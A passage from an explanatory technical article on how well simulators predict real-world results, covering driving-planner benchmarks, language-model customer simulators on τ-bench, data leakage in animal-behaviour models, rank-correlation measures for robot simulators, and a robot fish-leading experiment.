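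Dauner and colleagues reported a similar result in 2023 for planners tested on nuPlan, a benchmark built from real driving. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) write in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* that Dauner's team found no meaningful correlation between how closely a planner matched the human path and how well it drove in closed loop. The best open-loop planner in the 2023 nuPlan competition drove poorly in closed loop. Wang and colleagues also cite a small network that matched the best open-loop scores on another benchmark using only the car's own speed and acceleration. This is the copycat problem again, because a car mostly continues what it was just doing.

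The mismatch comes partly from compounding error and partly from the fact that recorded drivers don't react to the planner. If a planner cuts in just ahead of another car, the recorded car carries on as before and the manoeuvre looks safe, but a real driver might brake or swerve. A very timid planner also looks safe in an open-loop test, but in live traffic it may never enter a gap. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that open-loop scores often penalise valid alternatives. If the human waited behind a parked van and the planner steers safely round it, the difference counts as an error.

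### A better open-loop score

NAVSIM, a newer benchmark, still replays the other cars, but it scores a four-second plan on safety and progress instead of its distance from the human path:

score = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12

NC is 0 if the plan causes a serious collision, and DAC is 0 if it leaves the road, so either mistake makes the whole score 0. TTC rewards a safe margin before any possible collision, C rewards comfort, and EP rewards progress along the route.

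Wang and colleagues collected published results for planners also tested in closed loop on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 routes in CARLA. For seven planners, distance from the human path hardly predicted the closed-loop score. The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36, although the seven published pairs of scores yield −0.14. Neither value differs reliably from zero. For eight planners with NAVSIM scores, the rank correlation between those scores and the closed-loop scores was 0.90.

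The planner SafeDrive ranked third of the eight on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive. It had the best scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road. Wang and colleagues attribute its lower rank on Bench2Drive to its caution, because closed-loop tests penalise slow driving. That explanation is doubtful, since they also say that the scoring rules used for these results report slow driving separately. Timeouts could still have lowered its score.

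Eight planners is a small sample, and they differ in sensors and training data as well as design. Open-loop error may be a better guide when comparing versions of one design. Wang and colleagues cite work at Waymo, the self-driving taxi company, in which open-loop error and closed-loop failures fell together in a regular way as researchers increased the data and computing power for one family of networks. The relation did not hold across different designs.

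### Traffic that reacts

Even in a closed-loop test, the other cars may replay a recording instead of reacting to the planner. *CaRL* (2025) compares the two kinds of traffic on the nuPlan benchmark. Diffusion Planner, a network trained to imitate human drivers, scored 90 out of 100 with replayed traffic and 83 with reactive traffic. The paper's own planner, also called CaRL, learned in simulation from simple rewards and scored 91.3 and 90.6.

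The reacting cars in that test followed the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap to the car ahead. IDM cars keep to their lanes and respond poorly to a car approaching from the side. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which introduced the benchmark's baseline results, also warns that the IDM planner with the best closed-loop score had an unfair advantage, because it drove among cars that followed a similar formula.

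*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced IDM with a network trained on recorded traffic to control the cars nearest the planner. The table shows scores out of 100 on the benchmark's difficult scenes.

| Planner | Type | IDM traffic | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | Rules | 62.3 | 57.5 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| PlanTF | Trained network | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| Diffusion Planner | Trained network | 68.8 | 75.7 |
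| Replay of the human driver | Recording | 68.8 | 85.9 |

PDM-Closed scored higher than both trained networks in IDM traffic but lower than both in learned traffic. On randomly chosen scenes it still outscored both, with 90.6 to Diffusion Planner's 88.5, so the choice of traffic model mattered most in the hard scenes.

The last row helps show what was wrong with IDM traffic. The recorded human really drove through the scene, yet the replay scored below PDM-Closed because the IDM cars no longer moved as the real ones had. The learned traffic fits the recording much better, but the comparison favours it because it learned from similar recordings and only the cars most relevant to the planner react, while the rest replay the log. It also uses the same kind of network as Diffusion Planner, so it may favour network planners much as IDM traffic favoured IDM planners.

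The scoring may also favour planners that imitate human driving. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) reports that some of nuPlan's sub-scores compare the planner with the human recording and penalise any departure from it, even when the driving is good. As traffic reacts more, even a good planner has more reason to depart from the recording.

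*When Planners Meet Reality* (2025) reports a different overall result with another learned traffic model. Nearly all of the 14 planners tested scored lower than they had in IDM traffic, although many improved at lane changes and turns. Planners trained in closed loop were the best and most stable. In artificially difficult scenes, all the trained planners got worse abruptly, while the rule-based ones still drove reasonably. A planner's rank can therefore depend on which model simulates the other drivers. These comparisons are all between simulations, so they can't show which ranking would hold on a real road.

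### Language models that play the customer

Customer service AI agents have a similar problem, but researchers have compared their simulated customers with real people. The usual test is τ-bench, which has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. A language model plays a customer with a set of instructions, such as to return an air purifier, and chats with the agent. The agent can look up and change records in a database. It succeeds if the database ends in the expected state and the customer has received any information the task requires.

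For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (March 2026) recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customer. They collected three conversations for each of 165 tasks, always with GPT-5.2 as the agent. They then gave the same tasks to 31 simulators: 18 commercial models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, nine open models such as DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi-K2.5, and four small models trained specifically to imitate users or people.

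Zhou and colleagues combine six scores into a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100:

USI = [D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100·(1 − ECE) + 100·(1 − MAE)] / 6

The D scores cover communication style, how the customer gives information, clarification, and reactions to errors. Each averages several measures, and each measure compares the simulator's value M with the human value H:

score = 100 · 2·min(M, H) / (M + H)

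People were polite in 15.3% of their messages and GPT-4o in 49.0%, which gives a score of 48. The formula depends only on the ratio of the two values, so 1% against 2% scores the same as 30% against 60%. It also compares averages, so a simulator that always behaved like the average person could score well without any of the variety of real customers.

ECE, the calibration error, is the average gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers across five levels of task difficulty. MAE is the average difference between simulated and human ratings of the agent, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table's row for people compares the three batches of human conversations with one another.

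| Customer | D1 style | D2 information | D3 clarification | D4 reactions | 100·(1 − MAE) | ECE | USI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 0.081 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 0.119 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.6 | 88.9 | 68.2 | 76.9 | 73.7 | 0.111 | 74.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 72.1 | 0.172 | 73.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.1 | 67.1 | 48.9 | 45.3 | 75.1 | 0.101 | 61.7 |
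| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 72.7 | 0.081 | 60.3 |
| HumanLM-opinion | 30.1 | 19.5 | 38.5 | 50.7 | 61.6 | 0.192 | 46.9 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 simulators. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ranked near the bottom, predicted the agent's success rates as accurately as results from one batch of people predicted results from another. The choice of simulator therefore depends on whether someone needs realistic conversations or only accurate success rates.

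The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% of the time. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode", because the simulated customers volunteer details early and cooperate when the agent makes a mistake. In the air purifier task, a person answered in fragments and took eight turns, while GPT-4o wrote full sentences and finished in three. Across all tasks, 29% of people's messages were three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's.

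The agent succeeded less often with the four specialised models than with human users. The researchers attribute this to the models' difficulty in following the task instructions, which is consistent with the models' low index scores.

### Kinder ratings

After each conversation, people and simulators filled in the same survey. GPT-5.1, the simulator that Zhou and colleagues examined in detail, rated the agent 1.11 points higher than people did for seeming human, on a three-point scale. Its ratings were also 0.83 points higher for willingness to use the agent again, on a five-point scale, but slightly lower (by 0.15 points) for whether the agent had completed the task.

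People also disagreed with τ-bench's automatic check. They judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed it to be successful, and a third of those that passed to be failures or only partly successful. Some of the disagreement probably comes from requests that the shop's or airline's policy forbids, because a correct refusal can pass the check and still leave the customer without what they asked for.

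### Whom the simulators represent

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, January 2026) tested GPT-4o as the agent on the retail tasks, changing only the model that simulated the customer. The agent's success rate across all 115 tasks was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who switched simulators could therefore mistake a higher success rate for a better agent.

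For the comparison with people, the researchers chose 18 tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. They set the levels by running each task five times with GPT-4o as the customer. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each completed four tasks. The American groups were white speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The table gives results for participants aged 18 to 34, with calibration error in percentage points.

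| Participants | Calibration error | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, AAVE | 18.9 | 41.0% |

The simulated customers represented AAVE speakers and Indian participants least accurately. The agent's success rates did not differ statistically significantly between countries, but they did between the two American groups. Across all ages, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with AAVE speakers. Among those aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the older AAVE group had only 22 people. Race and dialect always varied together in this sample, so the study can't separate their effects.

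Success rates with simulated customers were also a poor guide to how difficult tasks were with real people. With American participants, the agent succeeded on 30.8% of attempts at tasks it had never completed in simulation, and on 39.0% of attempts at tasks it had completed in 60% of simulated runs. Part of the gap between 0% and 30.8% would appear even with a perfect simulator, because Seshadri and colleagues used the same five runs to sort the tasks and to set the simulated success rates. If the agent's true success rate on a task is 20%, it has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row, which would put the task in the 0% group. The shortfall at 60% is harder to explain this way, but it involves only three tasks.

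The researchers then read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% and 24.5% of these failures, respectively, and the customer alone for 40.0% and 62.2%.

Real customers forget details and give wrong ones, and an agent should cope with that. But a participant who misreads the role-play instructions can ask for the wrong item, receive it and leave satisfied, and τ-bench still records a failure. Someone returning their own air purifier could not make that mistake. Some of the gap between 63.6% and 77.8% in the March study may therefore come from role-playing rather than from weaknesses that real customers would expose. If so, the gap overstates how much simulators make agents look too good.

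### Attempts to fix the simulators

Telling simulators to behave differently has had mixed results. Seshadri and colleagues asked GPT-4o to be less polite, which reduced the calibration error by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers and 6.2 for Indian participants but increased it by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulator a local name and city reduced the error by 7.9 points for India and increased it by 8.6 for Kenya. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration. On 50 tasks, its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, partly because it expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people.

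The March study partly repeats the January one with newer models, and the gap remained. Newer simulators were not consistently better. The index rose from 62.1 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 13 points below Gemini 2.0 Flash. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the agent with Gemini 3.1 Pro and retested five simulators, the ranking changed little, although they still compared the simulators with people who had talked to GPT-5.2. Developers have since released stronger models, so the scores are dated, but these results give little reason to expect that general progress alone will close the gap.

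### The case for simulated customers

Simulated customers allow tests that would be impractical with people. Seshadri and colleagues allowed 35 to 40 minutes for four tasks. At that pace, the 495 human conversations in the March study would take nearly 80 hours for a single agent. The 31 simulators produced more than 15,000 conversations, which would take people about 2,400 hours. A developer can also run the same simulator on the same tasks after every change to an agent, whereas a person would remember the tasks from the first time. Results still vary between runs. Success rates in the January study had standard deviations of 1.2 to 3.5 points across three runs.

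Inflated success rates would matter little if simulators still ranked agents correctly. A simulator that added ten points to every agent's score would still put the best one first. But if one agent copes badly with vague or impatient customers, a simulator that plays cooperative customers could rank it too high. Neither study can show how often this happens, because each paired its human participants with only one agent. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare many agents first, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking holds.

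## How transfer is tested

Repeating a simulator's tests with real people, as Zhou and colleagues recommend for simulated customers, takes time and money. Tests with live animals and real robots do too, so researchers usually begin with cheaper checks that reveal less. The table lists the common tests from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Random held-out frames | A poor fit to the recordings | Whether the model works for another animal or on another day |
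| Held-out individuals | Reliance on quirks of the animals in the training data | The effect of another tank, light level or group size |
| Held-out conditions | Failure in one particular new tank or light level | Failure in other conditions, or beside a live partner |
| Another simulator | Reliance on details of one simulator | Faults that both simulators share |
| Live closed loop | Real reactions that differ from the predicted ones | Reactions in situations that the controller never brings about |

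The order is only a rough guide, because the tests check different things. For instance, a live test in a small tank gives no evidence about a large one, but recordings from a large tank do.

### How neighbouring frames leak across a split

To test a model on held-out frames, researchers fit it to part of the data and measure its error on the rest. If they pick the test frames at random, most come from just before or after a training frame. The tetra network, for example, works in steps of 0.12 seconds, in which a fish swimming at 10 cm per second moves only 1.2 cm. If 80% of the steps are in the training set, a test step has a 96% chance of having at least one immediate neighbour in that set (1 − 0.2² = 0.96).

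A model could therefore score well by finding the most similar training step and copying what the fish did next, a problem statisticians call leakage. *Practical guidelines for validation of supervised machine learning models*, written for researchers who classify animal behaviour, warns that leakage hides overfitting, because the test data resemble the training data more than new data would.

*Handcrafted Features Versus Learned Representations for IMU-Based Goat Behavior Classification* measures the effect in programs that use motion-sensor data to recognise what a goat is doing. The researchers kept only bouts of behaviour lasting at least 180 seconds and cut them into 10-second windows, so each bout supplied at least 18. A random split put windows from the same bout in both the training and test data. When the researchers instead tested the programs on goats that weren't in the training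 data, scores fell by 0.044 to 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper cites larger drops in cattle, from 0.89–0.94 to 0.64–0.76 in one study and from 0.81–0.93 to 0.15–0.80 in another. Some of each drop reflects real differences between animals, and these comparisons don't separate that from the effect of having neighbouring windows in both sets.

Shulman (2026), in *Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics*, isolated the effect of leakage in a network that predicts how a 27 g drone moves. Two versions of the network each learned from 16,000 short samples of flight. For one version, a quarter of the samples came from the 26 flights used in the test, mostly from the same stretches it was tested on. That version's error when predicting one second ahead was 12.1% lower (26.2 cm against 29.9 cm). The 95% interval for the difference just included zero, so the result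 counted as negative under the rule Shulman had fixed beforehand. At half a second and two seconds, its error was 17.8% and 10.4% lower, and those intervals excluded zero. Leakage probably made this network look more accurate than it was, but by far less than one might expect from the cattle figures.

The remedy is to split the data by whole recordings or, better, by individual. *Challenges of machine learning model validation using correlated behaviour data* recommends holding out individuals because a typical dataset has thousands of data points from only a handful of animals. *A benchmark for computational analysis of animal behavior, using animal-borne tags* (2023) divides the animals into five groups and tests on each in turn. When fish are recorded in pairs, a researcher has to hold out every recording of a test fish, including those with other partners.

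Test data can also leak through the researchers' decisions. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) advises against letting test data influence the choice of model, the preprocessing or the decision to stop training. The tetra network does not meet this standard, because Papaspyros and colleagues selected its design using the same kind of measure they later reported.

### Leaving out a whole arena

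Even a new individual in the same tank is a weak test of a model meant for a different tank. *Evaluating Near-Perfect Accuracy Claims in Machine-Learning-Based Leak Detection for Two-Phase Pipelines* (2026) makes the same point about pressure recordings from pipes. Two recordings at the same flow rates resemble each other more than two recordings at different flow rates, even if the two at different rates are only seconds apart. The paper therefore holds out one flow condition at a time, because "the independence unit is the condition, not the window".

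Calovi and colleagues measured single tetras in three tanks. As a small test of transfer, a researcher could hold out the data from each tank in turn and use the other two to predict how strongly a fish in the held-out tank turns away from the wall. One simple prediction is the average of the other two values. Another assumes that the strength changes linearly with the wall's curvature, 1/R.

| Hidden tank (radius R) | Measured strength (radians) | Average of the other two | Straight line in 1/R |
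|---|---|---|---|
| 17.6 cm | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| 25 cm | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 35.3 cm | 0.10 | 0.26 | −0.07 |

Both methods fail, with average errors of 0.19 and 0.18 radians respectively, which are larger than the whole response in two of the three tanks. In the largest tank, the straight line predicts that the fish turns towards the wall. A random split would have hidden this failure because every tank would have contributed kicks to the training data. A model could then have learned a separate strength for each tank and predicted the test kicks well, but it would have had no basis for predicting the strength in a fourth tank.

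With data from three arenas, a model can be tested on an arena left out of its training in only three ways, however many kicks were recorded in each. *Model validation in machine learning* makes the same point about medical data from three hospitals, where leaving out one hospital at a time is valuable but can't show how a model would perform in hospitals in general.

Large models need this kind of test too. *Uranus* (2026) describes a model that generates video of what a robot's cameras would show if the robot made given movements. Five people judged whether the generated videos matched the real outcomes. On average they accepted 86% of 100 examples from the training data, but only 58% of 50 held-out examples, which included less familiar combinations of scene and task. The developers also held out all data from one of 13 institutions, but illustrate the result with just two successful examples.

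### Another simulator or a live partner

A recording doesn't change in response to a controller's actions, so testing how the controller affects its surroundings requires an environment that does. The cheapest option is a second simulator, such as the swarm researchers' pseudo-reality. But a controller that succeeds there may still fail on a real robot, because the two simulators may share a mistake, such as treating soft objects as rigid.

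The simulator itself can be checked against a real robot without running a new controller. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a measure called offline replay error. Engineers record a real robot's actions and positions, feed the same actions to the simulated robot, and average the squared distance between the two paths:

E = (1/T) · Σ |s_sim(t) − s_real(t)|²

Here s is the robot's state and T is the number of steps. A large error is a clear warning, but a small error covers only the situations in that recording, and training in the simulator may lead a controller into others.

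A live closed-loop test includes the real partner's reactions, but the cause of a failure can be hard to identify, as it was with the robotic tetra. Live tests are also slow. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) needed 40.5 hours to send a wheeled robot on 405 short trips across a room, while their simulator completed the matching trips in under a minute.

### What to compare a score with

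A distance between simulated and real behaviour means little without a baseline, which is the distance between two sets of real data. For pairs of live tetras, that baseline was a Hellinger distance of 0.10. The Wasserstein distance also needs a baseline, because it is almost never zero for small samples. Suppose a robot leads live fish to a goal 2, 10 and 30 times in three trials, and 5, 12 and 19 times in three more. The sorted counts differ by 3, 2 and 11, so the distance between these two samples from the same kind of fish is the mean difference, 5.3 goals. A model at a distance of 5 from one of the samples would be about as close to it as the other sample of live fish is.

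Researchers should also run the same test on a trivial model. For one-step error, this could be a rule that predicts the fish will keep its current speed and direction, which is often right while a tetra glides. If a trained network barely beats that rule, its low error is not evidence that it has learned anything about social behaviour. In the swarm experiments, the trivial model was a random walk.

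The observables should cover both short and long timescales. Comparing only single frames would have missed the tetra network's main temporal weakness, which was that a fish's present movement was too weakly linked to its earlier movement. Some changes, such as an animal's gradual loss of interest in a robot, take minutes to appear and can be seen only in trials that last that long.

### Whether a simulator ranks controllers correctly

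Developers often use a simulator to choose between controllers, and for that purpose the scores don't have to be accurate as long as the order is right. The usual measure is the Pearson correlation between the controllers' simulated scores x and real scores y:

r = Σ(x_i − x̄)(y_i − ȳ) / √(Σ(x_i − x̄)² · Σ(y_i − ȳ)²)

Here x̄ and ȳ are the averages. The correlation is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line, and close to 0 if the simulated scores don't help predict the real ones. Kadian and colleagues call this quantity the Sim2Real Correlation Coefficient when each point represents a controller.

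In one study, researchers trained nine controllers to navigate by camera, scanned a room with cardboard obstacles to make a simulated copy, and ran every controller in both. In the simulator, nearly all the controllers reached almost every destination. On the robot, their success rates varied widely, and the correlation between simulated and real success was 0.18. The controllers had learned to exploit the way the simulated robot slides along walls, whereas the real robot stops when it hits one. When the researchers turned off sliding in the simulator, the correlation rose to 0.844.

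That figure is somewhat inflated, because Kadian and colleagues tried 22 settings (sliding on or off, with 11 levels of motor noise) and kept the one that gave the best result on the same nine controllers. The best setting had sliding switched off, which makes physical sense, but it also had no motor noise, even though real motors are noisy. They suspect that their noise model was wrong.

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, point out two weaknesses of the Pearson correlation. It penalises a simulator that gets the order right if the relation is curved, and it can change drastically with small measurement errors when the controllers perform about equally well. They propose the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). If the simulator puts controllers i and j in the wrong order, the violation V(i, j) is the difference between their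 real scores, and otherwise it is 0. Then

MMRV = (1/N) · Σ_i max_j V(i, j)

so each of the N controllers contributes its worst violation. Lower is better.

The table applies this to five of Kadian and colleagues' nine controllers. Scores range from 0 to 1 and are higher for controllers that reach the destination by a short path.

| Controller | Real score | Simulator with sliding | Simulator without sliding |
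|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| C | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| D | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| E | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.42 |

The real order is A, B, C, D, E. With sliding, the simulated order is A, D, B, E, C, which reverses three pairs. The violations are 0.06 for the pair B and D, 0.01 for C and D, and 0.15 for C and E. Each controller's worst violation is then 0 for A, 0.06 for B and for D, and 0.15 for C and for E, so the MMRV is (0 + 0.06 + 0.15 + 0.06 + 0.15)/5 = 0.084. The Pearson correlation is 0.49. Without sliding, the simulated order matches the real one, so the MMRV is 0, and the correlation rises to 0.89. Over all nine controllers, the simulator still reverses 5 of the 36 pairs without sliding, compared with 9 with sliding.

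An ordinary rank correlation depends only on positions in the ranking, so it doesn't reflect how similarly C and D performed on the robot. MMRV can make a poor simulator look good when the controllers' real scores are close, because no violation can exceed the difference between the best and worst real scores. If five controllers all succeed between 50% and 52% of the time, the MMRV can't be above 0.02, even for a simulator that ranks them at random. Neither measure detects a simulator that overestimates every success rate by 20 percentage points.

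### Recent results for robots

By 2026, many robot simulators had reported rank scores, which varied widely. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reported a correlation of 0.96 with 752 real trials of picking up objects. The correlation was also positive for opening and closing things, but less certain because there were fewer real trials.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three other simulators on the same nine tabletop tasks. The researchers tested five robot policies, here called A to E, and changed the scene's appearance, its layout, the wording of the instruction or the object to handle. Each table entry lists the policies from best to worst.

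| What changed | Real robots | VLA-Arena | SIMPLER | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | E C A D B | C B A E D | E D C A B | C E B A D |
| Layout | C A E B D | C E A D B | E C D A B | C E A B D |
| Instruction | C A B E D | C A B E D | C E D A B | C E B A D |
| Object | C E A D B | C A B E D | – | C E B A D |
| Average Pearson correlation | – | 0.725 | 0.402 | 0.785 |

VLA-Arena ranked the policies in the same order as the real tests when the instruction changed, but its ranking was unrelated to the real one when the appearance changed. A single overall score for a simulator can therefore hide how well it predicts results under the change that matters to a developer. With only five policies, a random ranking is correct once in 120 times, so at least one perfect match in 11 comparisons would occur by chance about 9% of the time. Each real success rate is based on about 45 trials,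 so the standard error is around 7 percentage points for a policy that succeeds half the time.

Li and colleagues introduced the SIMPLER simulator in 2024 and reported a strong correlation between its results and real performance. The lower score in 2026 came from tests with newer policies, a different robot and different tasks. How well a simulator's results correlate with real performance depends on the policies and tasks used to measure it.

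Another approach replaces the physics simulator with a video model. The model predicts the next camera images from the robot's actions, and the policy chooses its next actions from those images. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), from Google DeepMind, compares such predictions with more than 1,600 real trials. The video model ranked eight policies accurately in familiar scenes but underestimated how often each would succeed. The researchers also edited the starting images to add distracting toys, a new background or a new object to handle, and built matching real scenes. For the best policy, the model correctly predicted that a new object would reduce success the most and the toys the least, with a correlation of 0.86 and an MMRV of 0.06. Each episode lasted only eight seconds, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere while the gripper was touching something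 else.

Other video models err in the opposite direction and predict too much success. *DreamTrue* (2026) compares two of them with a physics simulator. The line that best fits the baseline model's predictions is

predicted success = 0.919 × actual success + 0.087

A policy that always fails would appear to succeed 8.7% of the time, while one that succeeds 90% of the time would appear to succeed 91.4% of the time. The baseline model makes weak policies look better than they are because it generates successful outcomes for grasps that actually fail. The paper's own model cut the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

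*GroundedDream* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that more training on pixels doesn't fix such mistakes. The pixel error kept falling slowly, but the model soon stopped getting better at telling successful sequences of actions from failed ones. Before the researchers corrected the model, it ranked a failed sequence above a successful one about 29% of the time. The contact that decides whether a grasp holds takes up only a small part of the image, so getting it wrong barely changes the pixel error.

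Errors like these can reverse the ranking of policies. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) tests three policies on 17 tasks inside several video models. With two sampling steps per prediction, the models trained only to reconstruct images ranked the policy Octo above OpenVLA, although OpenVLA does better on real robots. The researchers also checked the program that classifies the videos as successes or failures, using 24 successes and 24 failures filmed on real robots. It classified six of the failures as successes, so its errors can account for part of an inflated success rate.

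Two of the best published scores come from tests that were easier than they appear. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), a video model predicted the success rates of six policies with a correlation of 0.983 and an MMRV of 0.002. But the researchers supplied each policy's sequence of actions, so the policies never had to react to the generated images. If the actions came from real runs, they can also reveal the outcome, because a robot that misses an object may reach for it again. *Uranus* reports a closed-loop test of nine policies, with a correlation of 0.98 and an MMRV of 0.01. But the test compared the video model with another simulator, RoboTwin, and the developers had trained the model on RoboTwin data that included 7,891 failed attempts.

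The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a model tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the video. Kadian and colleagues had the same problem with their sliding robots.

### A robot that leads live guppies

Hocke and colleagues used this kind of exploitation to test fish models. If a robot learns to lead a simulated fish by exploiting the model's responses, the same method should work on live fish unless the model is wrong about how they respond.

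They used four models of a guppy, including their zone model and their trained network. In the simplest, called the "following" model, a fish always turns towards its nearest neighbour and swims at a constant speed. In the force model, a fish tries to keep a preferred speed and stay 5 cm from its neighbour.

For each model, the researchers trained a separate robot policy by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and learns from rewards. The policy earned a point whenever the simulated fish entered a goal area with a 5 cm radius, and lost a tenth of a point whenever the robot came within 3 cm of a wall. The policy chose a new direction once per second.

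The policies then steered a 3D-printed guppy in a 1 m × 1 m tank, using a magnet underneath. Each time the fish reached the goal, the goal switched to the opposite corner. Each policy had 18 trials of 15 minutes with a live female guppy and 18 matching trials in simulation. The gap in the table is the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of goals per trial in the simulated and live trials, with its 95% interval.

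| Fish model used in training | Simulated goals, total | Live goals, total | Simulated goals per trial | Live goals per trial | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following | 1,087 | 177 | 60.4 | 9.8 | 51.3 (44.5–56.6) |
| Zones | 733 | 104 | 40.7 | 5.8 | 34.9 (31.3–37.9) |
| Forces | 917 | 378 | 50.9 | 21.0 | 29.9 (21.2–38.6) |
| Network | 212 | 232 | 11.8 | 12.9 | 7.8 (5.3–11.0) |

For the zone and force models, the gap equals the difference between the averages, because the simulated fish did better in every pair when the trials were sorted and matched from worst to best. The network's gap is 7.8 goals even though its average differs from the live average by only 1.1, so comparing averages alone would have missed most of the gap. Across the network's 18 pairs, the differences add up to about 140 goals (18 × 7.8). Since the live total is 20 higher, the live fish must have been ahead by a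 total of about 80 goals in some pairs and behind by a total of about 60 in others. Some live guppies followed the robot far more than any simulated fish did, and others far less.

As a baseline, a permutation test shuffled the labels "simulated" and "live" among the 36 trials many times and recalculated the distance each time. For all four models, the distance with the true labels was larger than at least 99% of the shuffled ones, so even the network's gap was larger than expected by chance.

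The researchers also compared nine other observables, including speed, turning, alignment, and the distances to the robot and the wall. They compared whole trials rather than treating each video frame as separate evidence, because frames a fraction of a second apart are nearly identical. The network had the best average rank (1.22, where 1 is the smallest gap), followed by the force model (2.11), the zone model (3.11) and the following model (3.56).

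These observables matter because a poor model can also produce a small gap in goals. If a simulated fish ignored the robot completely, the policy would learn nothing useful and reach few goals in simulation or with live fish, so the gap would be small. The network has the smaller absolute gap, but relative to the number of simulated goals, its gap is larger, at 66% compared with 59% for the force model. The network's lead is more convincing because it also holds for most of the other observables.

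Hocke and colleagues ran every policy with every fish model to check that the differences came from the models rather than from luck in training. The gap between repeated simulations was at most 1.22 goals when a policy ran with the model it had trained on, and between 7.90 and 47.54 goals with any other model. They also trained five more policies per model from different random starts, and the variance in the average number of goals was 134 times as large between models as between policies for the same model. These simulations show that each policy is specialised for its own model, but only the live trials show which model is closest to a guppy.

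The live results also show that a policy can succeed at the task even if the model it was trained on is unrealistic. The policy trained on the force model led live guppies to the most goals, 378, and would be the best choice for someone who only wants to move guppies around. But the force model exaggerates how readily a guppy follows, since its simulated fish reached more than twice as many goals as the live ones. The policy trained on the following model learned to swim to the goal and wait, regardless of what the fish did. It still reached 177 goals with live guppies, more than the policy trained on the zone model, even though a school of fish that behaved like the following model would collapse to a single point.

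None of the four models reproduced the long pauses of live guppies, and in all of them the simulated fish faced the robot too often. The models also failed to reproduce a gradual loss of interest. Across the live trials, goals per minute fell by 2.6% each minute. The researchers call this decline shallow, but by the last minute it adds up to about 31% (1 − 0.974¹⁴). In simulation the rate rose slightly, a difference that a two-minute trial would barely have shown.

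The robot's limits affect all these results. It can't match a guppy's sudden bursts of speed, so the policies mostly attract the fish and seldom drive it. Another robot might expose different faults in the same models.

The comparison also doesn't show that networks are better than rule-based models, because neither the zone model nor the force model was tuned to guppies. Both were designed for groups, not for one fish and a robot. A fairer comparison would use a rule-based model fitted to guppy recordings, as Calovi and colleagues fitted theirs to tetras.

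## What makes a controller transfer better

The right remedy depends on why a controller fails. Recordings from a second tank can help distinguish a wall rule from a centre rule, but they won't help a robot whose motors respond late. Remedies also have drawbacks, usually extra experiments or worse performance under the original condition.

### More varied recordings

If a model fails in a new arena or at a new light level, the most direct remedy is to train it on recordings from several arenas or light levels. For example, the networks that predict pedestrians' speeds did best when their training data included both the corridor and the bottleneck. The conditions have to vary independently, or the model can't separate their effects. Two tank sizes and two light levels require four sets of recordings, and adding two group sizes raises that to eight. Five levels of each of these three conditions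 would require 125, so researchers have to choose the few conditions they expect to matter most.

Compounding error calls for examples of how to recover from the model's own mistakes. The standard way to collect them is DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), an algorithm that Ross and colleagues introduced:

1. Record the expert and train a first policy to copy the recorded actions.
2. Let the policy act, and record the states it reaches.
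3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
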